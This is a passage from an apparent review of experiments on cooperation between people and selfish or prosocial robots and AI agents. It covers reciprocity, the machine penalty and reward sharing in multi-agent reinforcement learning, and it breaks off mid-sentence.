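A selfish robot can reduce a pair's output by withholding help and by leading the person to withhold help in return. Noormohammadi and colleagues saw signs of the second effect. Of the 17 people who worked with the self-serving arm, 11 skipped a turn at least once when they could have passed it an orange block. Two people said the arm's behaviour annoyed them, and others wanted to see whether it would hand over a green block if they held back the orange ones.

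A skipped turn moves no blocks, so this kind of pressure slows the pair down unless the robot responds. The arm could not learn from it because its planner did not estimate the person's strategy. With the other two arms, many people were more generous than they needed to be. Eleven of 17 people passed the assistive arm an orange block before finishing their own board, and 13 of 16 did so with the balanced arm. Some explained that they didn't want the arm to stand idle.

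In *Investigating cooperation with robotic peers* (Zanatto, Patacchiola and colleagues, 2019), 96 people played an investment game alongside a small humanoid robot. In each round, the person and the robot each received 10 units of play money and chose how much to invest with a second robot, the banker. The robot then revised its choice where the person could see it, and the person could then revise theirs. The banker tripled the combined investment and returned a percentage of it, minus a penalty equal to the difference between the two investments. The person and the robot received equal shares of this return. A "collaborative" robot revised its investment towards the person's first choice, while a "fixed" robot stayed close to its own first choice.

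People moved towards the robot's final choice, or already matched it, in 48% of rounds with the collaborative robot and 44% with the fixed one. Zanatto and colleagues conclude that people cooperated to reward a cooperative robot and acted selfishly to punish a selfish one. The difference between the two robots is statistically significant but small, and part of it may come from how rounds were scored. A person who stayed at her first choice was counted as cooperating if the collaborative robot moved to exactly that choice, but not if the fixed robot was several units away.

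The robot's manner had a larger effect than its strategy in some conditions. With a mean banker, who returned at most 30% of the tripled money, people cooperated in 51% of rounds with a robot that spoke, gestured and looked at them, but only 38% with a silent, motionless one. With a generous banker, who returned 50% to 80%, people cooperated less with the talkative robot (43%) than with the silent one (52%).

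The main results don't include the pair's earnings, and the cooperation score isn't a substitute for them. Suppose the banker returns 80%, the robot has settled on 6 units, and the person must choose between 9 and 6.

| Person invests | Penalty | Person ends with | Robot ends with | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 17.5 | 20.5 | 38 |
| 6 | 0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 36.8 |

Moving from 9 to 6 counts as cooperation. It raises the person's own earnings by 0.9 units but lowers the pair's by 1.2. With the mean banker, every unit invested loses money, so the pair earns most by investing nothing.

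The fixed robot isn't strictly self-maximising either. With the generous banker, the penalty means that each party earns more by matching the other's investment. A robot that maximised only its own earnings, and predicted that the person would keep to her first choice, would therefore have moved its investment towards hers.

Other experiments find a stronger response. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* reports on a repeated game with preprogrammed partners. The odds that a person cooperated were 2.34 times as high with a partner that always cooperated as with one that chose at random, and 0.56 times as high with one that always defected.

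The largest effect comes from a game in which people and robots could rescue each other. In *Strategic Shaping of Human Prosociality*, Zahedi, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 540 people play five rounds alongside an on-screen robot. The person and the robot collected separate sets of tokens from four rooms, and in each round one of them became trapped in a room. The other could free them by walking in, but this left less time to collect their own tokens. Nobody told the participants to help or whether the game was a competition, and their pay did not depend on their score.

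If the robot helped trapped people, the odds that people helped it were 10.42 times as high. An increase of this size in the odds would raise a 30% chance of helping to about 82%. Some robots also made the room flash when they were trapped. This appeared to raise the odds of help by a factor of 1.74, but the result was not statistically significant.

Gratitude may not be the whole explanation. Hu, Mehrotra and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Promoting Prosocial Interactions between Humans with Autonomous Agents*, used a similar game with 401 people, who met a new player in each of four rounds. Some were trapped in the first two rounds and rescued by robots. When they then met a trapped player whom they took to be human, they helped in 67% of third rounds and 74% of fourth rounds, compared with 34% and 37% among people who had never been trapped or rescued. Rescued people were also more likely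 to help a new robot, at 49% and 55%, compared with 33% and 36%.

Reciprocity was the most common reason people gave for helping. But among those who didn't help, 55 said they hadn't noticed the other player was trapped, and 22 didn't know how to help or that they could. A robot that rescues someone also shows that person what being trapped looks like and how a rescue works. Some of the extra help may have come from this knowledge rather than from gratitude, and either would raise the pair's output.

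People can reciprocate a robot's behaviour only if they can tell what it did. In the public goods game in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), players received only anonymous feedback about the group as a whole. Average contributions fell from about 40–50 tokens to 30–40 over ten rounds, and the curves largely overlapped whether the group's bot always cooperated, cooperated conditionally or contributed nothing. The curve for groups with the free-riding bot lay between the other two. A person working across a table from a robot arm would find it much easier to see whether the robot was cooperating.

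### What the pairs produced

Zahedi and colleagues ran a second experiment that measured output directly. They recruited 100 people for nine rounds of the rescue game and assigned them to robots with five different strategies. Under the researchers' own strategy, called the learned policy, the robot estimates how willing the person is to help and updates the estimate during the game. It helps or signals when the expected long-term benefit exceeds the cost. The table compares the other four strategies with the learned policy. Team tokens are the total that the person and the robot collected per round, and average scores ranged from roughly 40 to 60.

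| Robot's strategy | Team tokens per round | Share of people who helped the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Always helps and signals | +0.03 | −8 points |
| Helps only if the person helped last time | −5.2 | −4 points |
| Looks only one step ahead | −6.1 | −18 points |
| Never helps or signals | −13.0 | −17 points |

Teams earned about 13 fewer tokens per round with the never-helping robot than with the learned policy, and did as well with the always-helping robot as with the learned policy. Among these experiments, this is the clearest evidence that a machine's selfish behaviour can lower a pair's joint performance.

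The table shows that people helped the short-sighted robot about as rarely as the never-helping one, yet teams with the never-helping robot collected almost seven fewer tokens. A drop in people's willingness to help therefore can't explain the whole loss. Much of it probably came directly from the rounds when the robot left a person trapped.

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, found no such loss in a different game. They asked 287 people to work with software agents towards the highest possible team score. Each player steered an avatar towards moving targets worth up to 15 points, and a target disappeared once either player caught it. The "Ignorant" agent planned the best route for its own points without information about which target the person was chasing. The "Omit" agent used the same planner but left out the person's current target and any others on their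 path.

The Ignorant agent scored more points for itself than any other agent, while the people who played with it scored the fewest. With at most five targets on screen, people did better with every other type of agent, but the Ignorant agent's teams had the highest combined score, closely followed by the Omit agent's. With up to 15 targets, the Omit teams were slightly ahead, but Mayer and colleagues report a Bayes factor below 1 for that comparison, which means the data did not support a difference. A factor only a little below 1 would not be good evidence that the two were equal either.

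People disliked the Ignorant agent anyway. They chose it in only 20% of comparisons with other agents when targets were scarce and 23% when they were plentiful, compared with 65% and 62% for the Omit agent. Neither the person's score nor the agent's score predicted these choices well. People preferred agents whose scores were closer to their own, and when targets were scarce they avoided agents that took targets people were already chasing.

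The contrast between these two games fits the rule that ignoring a partner's payoffs lowers the joint result when the robot gains less than its partner loses. If the agent reaches a 10-point target just before the person, it gains the 10 points she misses, so the team loses only the value of her wasted trip. An agent that stays away from her targets avoids this waste but may pass up points it could have collected sooner. In the rescue game, the robot saves itself a short detour by leaving the person trapped, but she then cannot collect tokens in the other rooms for the rest of the round.

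Helping a partner can also make the joint task take longer. Bansal and colleagues studied supportive actions in a task where a physical robot arm and a person each had to bring their own blocks home from a shared table. The supportive robot sometimes moved one of the person's blocks closer to her, so that their arms would be less likely to cross later. In an earlier simulation with two arms, supportive actions cut safety stops from 7.3 to 2.4 in the harder layout, but the time until the slower arm finished rose from 15.9 to 18.6 seconds.

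Sixteen people then worked with the real robot, in both modes and both layouts. In the harder layout, where their blocks lay in front of the robot's, the supportive robot stopped less often and people rated it a better coworker. Neither difference appeared in the easier layout. People felt safe with the robot in both modes.

The supportive robot took 46 seconds longer on its own task, or roughly 20 seconds for each of the two or so extra moves it made per trial. The person's time did not change significantly, but it varied so much that a moderate saving could have gone undetected. She would have had to finish 46 seconds sooner for the pair's total time to stay the same. She also spent a larger share of her time waiting for the robot.

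Bansal and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between operational metrics, such as task time, and usability metrics, such as how people rate the robot. They suggest that acceptance may matter more than efficiency if a company uses a robot to spare its workers repetitive tasks and make their jobs more satisfying. The extra time also depends on the hardware. The arm moved slowly for safety, and a faster one would have spent less time on each supportive move.

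### Separating regard from everything else

The University of Michigan (2024) presented a study of robots that share people's priorities as a first attempt to test whether this improves trust and team performance. Three experiments, one each by Zahedi, Mayer and Bansal and their colleagues, compare more and less considerate machine partners and measure what the parties produce. There may be others. None of the three varies only how considerate the machine is, and only one uses a physical robot.

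In the rescue game, the robot that never helped also never signalled, so people may have left it trapped partly because they didn't notice. The missing signals probably account for less of the loss than the missing help, since signalling had a much weaker effect in the first experiment, but the second experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The learned policy's reward subtracts the robot's costs of helping and signalling and adds a bonus when the person seems inclined to help. It doesn't count the person's tokens directly, so the policy isn't a simple case of putting a positive weight on the partner's payoffs.

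In the target game, the Omit agent had information about where the person was going and the Ignorant agent did not. The experiment didn't include an agent that had this information but still took the person's targets whenever that was advantageous. The results therefore can't show how much of the difference came from having the information and how much came from leaving the person's targets alone.

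The supportive robot started with the blocks of its own that it could fetch without getting in the person's way, whereas the baseline robot picked its blocks in random order. The better order could reduce safety stops even if the robot never touched the person's blocks. A self-maximising robot might well choose the same order to avoid delays.

Other experiments confirm that better prediction can improve results without changing how much weight the robot gives its partner's payoffs. Bansal and colleagues studied object fetching with a robot that inferred which equilibrium a simulated person was following. This led to fewer than half as many collisions as the best alternative method and shortened the task, although the robot still minimised only its own cost. In *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), 32 people shared a painting task with a robot that refined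 its model of them over several rounds. Learning where they moved significantly reduced a measure of spatial conflict, and learning their timing significantly reduced a measure of time costs.

The defector in the band game and the never-helping robot in the rescue game also followed fixed rules rather than maximising their own payoffs. They did not learn selfish behaviour from their own rewards, as software agents do in the Coins game, or reason about their interests in words, as language-model agents can. A robot that maximised its own tokens might have rescued people in order to be rescued later. The 13-token loss is therefore the effect of never helping, which could be larger than the effect of a partner weight of zero.

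Noormohammadi and colleagues came closest to varying the weight alone, since their three arms used the same planner and differed only in q. But the planner assumed that the person would always choose the action that maximised the arm's reward. At q = 0, that reward included only the arm's goal, so the self-serving arm planned as if the person were also working toward that goal. At q = 0.5, the arm planned as if she were working toward both goals. Changing the weight therefore also changed the arm's model of the person. To isolate the weight, an experiment would have to give every arm the same prediction of what the person would do.

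## How do people respond to a machine that looks after itself?

A robot that ignores its partner's payoffs can also lower the joint result if the person notices and gives less in return. In the effort game, that response doubles the pair's loss. Whether the person gives less depends partly on how people treat selfish partners and partly on whether they treat a machine as a partner at all.

### What people do with human partners

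In a study reported in 1970, the psychologists Harold Kelley and Anthony Stahelski asked people whether they meant to cooperate or compete, then paired them in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperators who met a competitor soon became about as competitive as their partner. Competitors changed much less, and they tended to conclude that their partners had been competitive all along, so they missed their own part in their partners' change.

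A person's own social value orientation (SVO) still matters. A 2009 meta-analysis by Daniel Balliet and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.3 between SVO and cooperation in social dilemmas. SVO therefore accounts for roughly 9% of the variation in cooperation, and the partner's behaviour could account for much of the rest.

Most people seem to start out with some regard for a partner, even in tasks with no dilemma. Georgina Török and colleagues found in 2019 that people doing a two-part task usually picked the option with the lowest combined effort for the pair, even if it made their own part longer. The researchers call this "coefficiency".

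Curioni, Voinov and colleagues (2022), in *Human adults prefer to cooperate even when it is costly*, tested whether people would work with a partner even when it put them at a disadvantage. Participants cleared boxes from a touchscreen for one point each. On half of the trials, one member of the pair chose either to clear the boxes alone or to split the boxes and the points with the other. If they split them, both had to tap each box at the same moment. Splitting halved the chooser's points, so it was worthwhile only if it also halved the time.

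In the first experiment, people chose to work together 76% of the time, even though trials took 1.80 seconds together and 1.58 seconds alone. They did so 75% of the time when they had to reach a target score and 86% of the time when the coordination was harder. In a solo version, where people could use one hand or coordinate both, they chose both only 28% of the time, so they weren't drawn to coordination for its own sake.

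Curioni and colleagues suggest that acting together is rewarding in itself. Some choosers may also have wanted their partner to get half the points. Both motives help the pair, but they would help a robot partner only if people also had them when working with machines.

### Selfish, cooperative and fair agents

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, compared people's responses to three kinds of software agent and to other people. They recruited 1,152 students in three Chinese cities to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a student exchanged messages with a new partner, and then both chose whether to cooperate.

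The agents ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-4 and differed only in the character their instructions described. The selfish agent aimed to maximise its own payoff. The cooperative agent aimed to help the person and raise the joint outcome. The fair agent balanced its own interest against the collective interest, with slightly more emphasis on its own. These characters correspond loosely to partner weights of 0, 1 and a little under 1, but the agents followed a verbal description rather than a formula, and the fair character also included a dislike of unequal outcomes.

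Half of the students knew whether their partners were people or "intelligent machines", and the other half knew only that a partner could be either. The main results were the same in both halves. The figures here come from the informed half, which had 144 students for each type of partner.

Students cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other people. The difference of 0.11 standard deviations could easily be due to chance. They cooperated significantly less with the cooperative agents, by 0.52 standard deviations, and even less with the selfish ones, by 0.97.

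An earlier version of the paper, *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), gives percentages for broken promises, where a player agreed in the messages to cooperate and then didn't. It also gives the students' estimates of how often other participants cooperated. The students earned a bonus for correct estimates.

| Partner | Promises the partner broke | Promises students broke | Cooperation students expected from other participants |
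|---|---|---|---|
| Another student | 45.2% | 45.2% | 37.2% |
| Fair agent | 9.6% | 56.8% | 53.6% |
| Cooperative agent | 0% | 68.2% | 38.6% |
| Selfish agent | 71.7% | 79.2% | 22.4% |

Students broke more promises to every kind of agent than to each other. Fair agents made up for this by reaching agreements in 87.5% of cases, compared with 81.1% for cooperative agents and 79.7% for selfish ones. Multiplying the agreement rate by the rate at which students kept their word gives about 38% for fair agents, 26% for cooperative agents and 17% for selfish agents.

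The students knew they would never meet the same partner again, so they couldn't punish an agent that had cheated them or benefit later from treating one well. Retaliation therefore can't explain these differences the way it could in a repeated game with one partner, where a player can respond to a defection by defecting in the next round, and may cooperate to avoid that response.

They could still learn what to expect from the next agent. In the version of the tray game where a player who passes alone loses 2 points, a player with a weight of 0.5 passes only if she thinks there is at least a one in three chance that the other will too. A student who has met several selfish agents, which broke 72% of their promises, might put that chance at 28% and keep her block to protect herself from the next agent rather than to punish the last one.

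Expectations of this kind don't explain the result for cooperative agents. Those agents always kept their word, so they gave students more assurance of cooperation than the fair agents did, yet students broke promises to them more often.

Students' beliefs about each other may help to explain this. Those who played with cooperative agents were split between expecting other participants to exploit the agents and expecting them to reciprocate. Those who played with fair agents expected more cooperation from others than any other group did, including students who played with people. These beliefs correlated with a student's own cooperation more strongly than any rating of the partner did. Wang and colleagues think fair agents establish cooperation as a norm, but point out that their evidence is correlational. A student who has decided to exploit an agent may then assume that everyone else is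 doing the same.

Students rated both the fair and the cooperative agents as more trustworthy, likable and fair than human partners, but still cooperated less with the cooperative ones. So the more favourable ratings for cooperative robots in experiments such as the band game don't show that people will treat those robots well.

Wang and colleagues also fitted a curve relating students' cooperation to the share of promises an agent broke. It starts at about 32% cooperation for agents that never broke a promise, peaks at about 37% for agents that broke 18% of them, and falls to about 16% for agents that broke 90%. The initial rise is small, and it may reflect other differences between the cooperative and fair characters rather than a benefit from occasionally breaking promises. The curve pools all three characters, and the agents that never broke a promise include all the cooperative ones.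 When fair agents did break a promise, people who read their reasoning mostly attributed it to worry about risk or unequal outcomes.

The experiment measures how much people give, but the pair's result also depends on how much the agent gives. Cooperative agents cooperated almost every time, and fair agents did so less often. If each act of cooperation adds the same amount to the pair's total, as it does at the tray, the cooperative agents' contributions could make up for some or all of what the students held back. When the agents were selfish, both they and the students gave little.

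### Exploiting a machine that cooperates

The students' treatment of the cooperative agents is an example of the machine penalty, people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with other people. In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) review the evidence and call the penalty a recurrent finding. They cite an experiment by Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot and were told, truthfully or falsely, which it was. The bots elicited more cooperation than people did, but lost this advantage when players knew they were playing with a bot.

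Fear of a selfish machine could produce the same pattern, but other experiments suggest that people are exploiting the machine. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) describes 2021 work by Jurgis Karpus and colleagues, which found that people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human one, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilt about exploiting it. Wang and colleagues mention that human drivers are more likely to deny the right of way at a junction to an autonomous vehicle than to another human driver.

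The penalty varies with the kind of behaviour. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies that compared machine and human partners of equal ability. In nine studies of helping and sharing, people did less for a machine than for a human by 0.65 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. In 13 studies of strategic choices in economic games, the difference was only 0.09 and not statistically significant. In 23 studies of objective task performance, it was almost exactly zero.

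This makes sense if people put little weight on a machine's payoff but still look after their own. In a dictator game, where one player decides how much to give the other, a low weight reduces the gift. In many other games, cooperating also benefits the person who cooperates. Given the result for task performance, we can't assume that the machine penalty lowers what a pair produces, although the average includes many tasks that offered no reason to exploit a partner.

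Anwar and Georgalos found no penalty in repeated games once people could talk to the machine. In their laboratory experiment, 234 people played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2 or another person. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round. Players got 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the other player got nothing, which was 7 points more for the defector than mutual cooperation but 23 fewer for the pair.

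Without messages, people cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds, even though it almost always opened by cooperating. A single chat before the first round raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it to 85%. When they could chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points less with a human partner than with the AI. That difference was of borderline statistical significance and faded in the later games.

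People also appeared to use different strategies with human and AI partners. An estimated 40% played tit-for-tat with a human, copying the partner's last move, but none did with the AI. An estimated 40% cooperated unconditionally with the AI, compared with 15% with a human. Anwar and Georgalos caution that these strategies are hard to tell apart when hardly anyone defects. *A psychology and game theory approach to human–robot cooperation* (Hsieh, 2022) did find a tit-for-tat pattern in people's play with a small physical robot.

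Unlike the cooperative agents, the AI in these games retaliated once a person defected, and for longer than people do, though it rarely defected first. A person who exploited it had to keep playing with it, whereas the students in Wang's experiment could exploit an agent and move on. The comparison with human partners also has weaknesses. People had 120 seconds to chat with the AI and 40 with each other, and the two groups played in different cities. No pairs of people played without chat, so the experiment can't show whether there would have been a machine penalty without it.

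Other people in a group can also have the power to retaliate. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners assumed to be machines*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues had nearly 2,000 people play a repeated public goods game. Letting players either reward or punish each other increased cooperation with partners they took to be machines, but only letting them do both eliminated the machine penalty. When players see only anonymous group results, as in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, the group's behaviour predicts cooperation but a partner's label does not.

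### Who receives the machine's payoffs

A person who gives up a point to help a robot may reasonably ask who gains from it. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) reviewed the instructions of 160 experiments and found that 132 did not tell participants what happened to the machine's earnings. Much of the evidence on the machine penalty may therefore come from people who thought the money went to no one.

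An experiment with 1,198 people, 899 of whom made decisions, tested how much this matters. Some played a dictator game with 30 choices between two ways of dividing money, one of them better for the chooser. Others made the same choices after their partner had made a kind or unkind first move. The partner was either a person or a machine. For the machine, the instructions gave one of four explanations of who received its earnings, or no explanation.

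von Schenk and colleagues then estimated how much weight people gave to the partner's payoff when they were ahead of the partner. Their formula multiplies the partner's payoff by β and one's own by 1 − β, so w is β ÷ (1 − β).

| Partner, and who receives its earnings | Generous choices | Estimated w when ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 29.9% | 0.54 |
| A machine; another participant | 24.3% | 0.32 |
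| A machine; its programmer | 23.5% | 0.33 |
| A machine; the machine itself | 13.4% | about 0 |
| A machine; nobody | 9.4% | about 0 |
| A machine; no information | 14.5% | about 0 |

At the shared tray, passing a block is worthwhile for anyone who gives their partner's payoff a weight above one third. If these weights carried over to the tray, a person would pass blocks to another person, be close to indifferent about passing them to a robot that earned money for someone, and not pass them to a robot that earned money for no one. These weights apply only to people who are ahead. People who were behind gave their partner's payoff a weight close to zero, whether the partner was a person or a machine.

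With a human partner, β rose by 0.13 after a kind first move and by 0.10 after an unkind one. Von Schenk and colleagues interpret the rise after an unkind move as forgiveness. When no human received the machine's earnings, or people had no information about those earnings, neither move made a noticeable difference. People who see a robot in this way might neither punish its selfishness nor repay its help.

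People without information acted much like those who knew the machine kept its earnings. When asked afterwards where the money went, 41.9% of the people without information said nobody got it. In a follow-up with 150 people who read the same instructions but had no money at stake, only 18.2% said so. The players seem to have adopted the belief that made it easiest to keep the money.

If nobody actually benefits from the machine's payoff, ignoring it is not a mistake. Withholding help then lowers the sum of the two payoffs but leaves no one worse off. At a workplace, however, a robot arm usually fills its rack for someone, such as an employer or the next worker on the line. A person working with the arm might give its payoff more weight if told who benefits.

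*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) found little sign of such a benefit. In the experiment, 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over ten rounds. At least two of the three had to agree on how to divide 12 points, and they could leave the third with nothing. All the players were human, but some were labelled on screen as AI, and the instructions described the AI as acting either independently or on behalf of a human.

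In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned about 18% less than players labelled human. When players labelled human faced one opponent with each label, they opened by offering 3.3 points to the human and 2.4 to the AI. Other players also left those labelled AI out of agreements slightly more often, but most of the gap in earnings came from smaller shares. The gap was similar whether the AI was said to act for itself (16.0 pence per round) or for a human (14.8 pence), although the estimates are not precise enough to rule out a modest difference.

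In both experiments, people did worse when a machine represented them than when they took part in person. The results differ on whether having a human beneficiary helps, possibly because a dictator's gift depends only on the giver's preferences, while an offer also depends on what the other player seems likely to accept. Every agreement divided the same 12 points, so the AI label mainly moved money from one player to the other. This lowers the worse-off player's payoff but has much less effect on the total.

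### When a robot's speed changes a worker's pay

A robot can affect a person's effort without making any choice about her payoff. In *Monetary-Incentive Competition between Humans and Robots* (Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues), 60 people worked next to a robot arm for ten two-minute rounds. Both the person and the robot counted how often the letter G appeared in strings of text and put a block in the matching bin. The person could win a prize of up to $3.80 per round. Her chance of winning started at 50%, rose by one percentage point for each string she got right, and fell by one for each string the robot got right.

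Kshirsagar and colleagues set the robot's speed at random in each round, and the person could see the robot's projected score. When that score rose from 5 to 45, the person's score fell by an average of 1.7 points, or about 8%. People also liked a faster robot less and felt less competent beside it, even after the analysis accounted for their lower scores.

A person who cared only about her expected winnings would not respond this way, because each extra correct string adds one percentage point to her chance of winning, however fast the robot is. The researchers explain the response by arguing that people dislike disappointment, and that losing a prize disappoints them more when they expected to win it. If losses count twice as much as gains, then with a chance of winning p and a prize v, the feelings of gain and loss add up to −p(1 − p)v, which is most negative at even odds.

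If the robot is fast and her chance is 30%, raising it to 31% adds 0.01v in expected winnings but increases expected disappointment by 0.0039v. If the robot is slow and her chance is 70%, raising it to 71% adds 0.01v and also reduces expected disappointment by 0.0041v. The extra string is worth 0.0061v to her in the first case and 0.0141v in the second, so a slower robot gives her more reason to work.

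Under this account, the opposite should happen when the robot raises the person's chance of winning. Dreyfuss, Heffetz and colleagues (2023), in *Additive vs. Subtractive Earning in Shared Human-Robot Work Environments*, tested this with another 60 people, whose percentage chance of winning was their own score plus the robot's. Each extra point for the robot now went with an increase of 0.023 in the person's score, compared with a decrease of 0.043 in the first experiment. The increase alone could be due to chance, but the difference between the two experiments is statistically significant. People now liked the robot more when it was faster, and its speed did much less damage to their confidence.

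Both experiments show that a conflict between payoffs can discourage a person even when her partner has done nothing unfair. Neither tests a selfish robot, because the arm did not control its speed or how the person's pay depended on that speed. The discouragement had only a small effect on output. In the first experiment, when the robot counted 40 more strings, the person's count fell by less than two, so the pair still counted about 38 more. But her chance of winning the prize fell by almost 42 percentage points.

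## What happens when agents are trained only on their own reward?

The selfish robots and agents described so far followed fixed rules, planners or written instructions. Software agents can also become selfish through practice. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. It then adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to make actions followed by higher rewards more likely.

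Suppose two such agents play the tray game many times. The first passes with probability p and its partner passes with probability q. The first agent's average reward per round is

3q − p.

An agent trained only on its own reward can change how often it passes (p) but not how often its partner passes (q). Any increase in p lowers its reward, so each update reduces p, even if the partner passes every time. The partner's updates reduce q in the same way, until neither agent passes any blocks. A pass gives the receiver 3 points, but those points appear only in the receiver's reward, and the receiver doesn't control the pass.

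Giving the partner's reward a weight of w adds w × (3p − q) to the formula. The agent's score then changes with p at a rate of −1 + 3w, which is positive when w exceeds one third. The same threshold applies to an arm that plans its moves instead of learning them.

Researchers call this set-up independent learning, because each agent treats the other as part of its surroundings. In the stag hunt, two selfish learners can still settle on carrying the crate if both start out confident enough. But *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* describes two further obstacles in more complicated games: an agent's surroundings keep changing because its partner is learning too, and an agent that gets a poor reward can't easily tell whose actions caused it.

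### Selfish and prosocial agents in Coins

Coins, a common test for learning agents, puts two players of different colours in a small room where coins of both colours keep appearing. A player earns 1 point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the partner's colour, the partner loses 2 points.

Taking such a coin lowers the pair's total by 1 point. An agent with partner weight w values taking it at 1 − 2w, so it leaves the coin alone once w exceeds one half. If the partner would otherwise have collected the coin, the partner also misses that point, and the threshold drops to one third, as at the tray.

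In *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) trained agents with SVO angles of 0° and 45°, which correspond to partner weights of 0 and 1. The agents played with copies of themselves for 50 million training steps.

The 0° agents quickly learned to collect coins but never learned to leave their partner's coins alone. Their collective return, the sum of both players' points, stayed at about zero throughout training. The 45° agents learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but they came to avoid coins of their partner's colour, and their collective return rose markedly.

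The combined score of zero follows from the game's rules. Each coin a player takes adds 1 point to the sum if it is the player's own colour and subtracts 1 if it is the partner's. The two colours are equally common, so a player that takes every coin it can reach takes about as many of each. The selfish agents collected coins this way for the whole game, and their gains and losses cancelled out.

Both kinds of agent had the same network design, learning method and amount of practice, so the comparison isolates the effect of the partner weight better than the experiments with people and robots did. However, both players were software.

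### Which agents people wanted as partners

McKee and colleagues then had 501 people play Coins with the trained agents. To vary skill as well as selfishness, they made some agents "tremble" by replacing their chosen moves with random ones half the time. This gave them four agents, each either selfish or prosocial and either steady or trembling.

In the first study, 101 people played 12 one-minute games, three with each agent, and earned 10 cents per point. They rated the agent's warmth and competence after every game and stated a preference after every two games. The second study, with 99 people, gave both players 2 extra points for each coin either of them collected, so no one could lose points. In the third study, 301 people played one game with one agent and then chose whether to play the next game with it or alone.

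The two settings affected ratings as expected. In the third study, people rated the prosocial agents 3.14 out of 5 for warmth and the selfish ones 1.79. They rated the steady agents 3.75 for competence and the trembling ones 2.95.

The table shows how much the odds of preferring an agent, or of choosing to play with it again, changed with each factor when the other two stayed the same. A value of 2 means that the odds doubled when the factor increased by one standard deviation.

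| Factor | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived warmth | 3.02 | 5.56 | 2.27 |
| Person's own score | 2.13 | 1.50 | 1.47 |
| Perceived competence | 0.85 | 0.80 | no clear effect |

In all three studies, warmth was the best predictor of which agents people preferred. People also preferred agents with which they scored more, but score mattered less. One reason may be that the screen showed the last three coins collected but no running total, so people may have had only a rough idea of their scores.

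In the first two studies, people liked an agent less the more competent it seemed, which surprised McKee and colleagues, who had expected the opposite. Skill can make a selfish partner more harmful, and people in the second study did prefer the trembling selfish agent to the steady one. But lost points can't fully explain the effect of competence, because it remained after the analysis accounted for score.

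In McKee and colleagues' second study, people rated the selfish agents as slightly more competent than the prosocial ones, at 3.35 against 3.09. The researchers suggest that their instructions may have made the game seem competitive, so that people took selfishness for competence. But in the band game, the cooperating robot got the higher competence ratings.

In an experiment reported in *Partner perceptions during brief online interactions shape partner selection and cooperation*, people chose human partners after a short conversation and preferred those who seemed both warm and competent. They gave more weight to competence when the task depended on it, and to warmth when the task depended on trust. Warmth may matter even more when the partner is a machine. In a trust game played by 400 people in the United States, Samson and Zaleśkiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces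 trust towards them*, found that participants trusted AI agents less than humans, especially agents low in warmth.

Some people who played Coins with a selfish agent were furious, and one wrote of feeling "anger and hatred towards this green character". Prosocial agents made some people feel guilty, and one person tried not to take many points from an agent that was "too nice". McKee and colleagues point out that this guilt conflicts with the finding of Karpus and colleagues that people readily exploit a cooperative AI. Such guilt would help the pair because it restrains people even when the agent doesn't retaliate.

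The three studies are better evidence about preferences than about joint performance. In the first study, people's average bonus works out at about six points per game, but McKee and colleagues don't break this down by agent. The training runs show how much two selfish agents lose together. A person and a selfish agent might lose less between them, since the person could collect only coins of her own colour, but they might lose just as much if she took the agent's coins in revenge.

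### Changing the reward

The most direct remedy is reward sharing, in which the training program adds some of the partner's reward to the agent's own before each update. With equal sharing (w = 1), the rate at the tray changes from −1 to +2, so the updates push both agents towards passing. The program has to know the partner's reward to do this. It can read a software agent's reward from the game, but it needs another way to find out a human partner's goals when training a robot on them.

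Sharing rewards can also make learning harder. An agent that does nothing while its partner performs well still receives a good reward, so training may reinforce doing nothing. Researchers call this the "lazy agent" problem.

The experiments in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference* suggest that training agents only on their own reward can seriously hurt joint performance. In Cleanup, two agents earn points by picking apples, which grow only if an agent keeps a nearby river clean. Cleaning earns nothing, and an agent has to leave the orchard to do it. In Harvest, apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby, so agents that pick too fast destroy the supply. The table gives results for Harvest and for a hard version of Cleanup in which cleaning fails half the time.

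| What each agent's updates follow | Cleanup: pair's points per game | Cleanup: equality of points (1 = equal) | Cleanup: runs in which both agents cleaned | Harvest: pair's points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 120 | 0.34 | 0 of 10 | 490 |
| Average of both rewards | 180 | 0.06 | 0 of 10 | 580 |
| Own reward minus a penalty for inequality | 140 | 0.60 | 2 of 10 | 430 |
| Altruism combined with fairness | 310 | 0.77 | 9 of 10 | 720 |

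Reward sharing raised the pair's total reward in both games. But in every Cleanup run, one agent did the cleaning while the other picked nearly all the apples. Agents trained on the combination of altruism and fairness cleaned only slightly more in total, yet earned far more. Their outcome would also have scored higher on the sharing agents' own objective, so the sharing agents fell short because of what they learned rather than what they were trained to maximise.

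The combined method replaces an agent's own return in each update with

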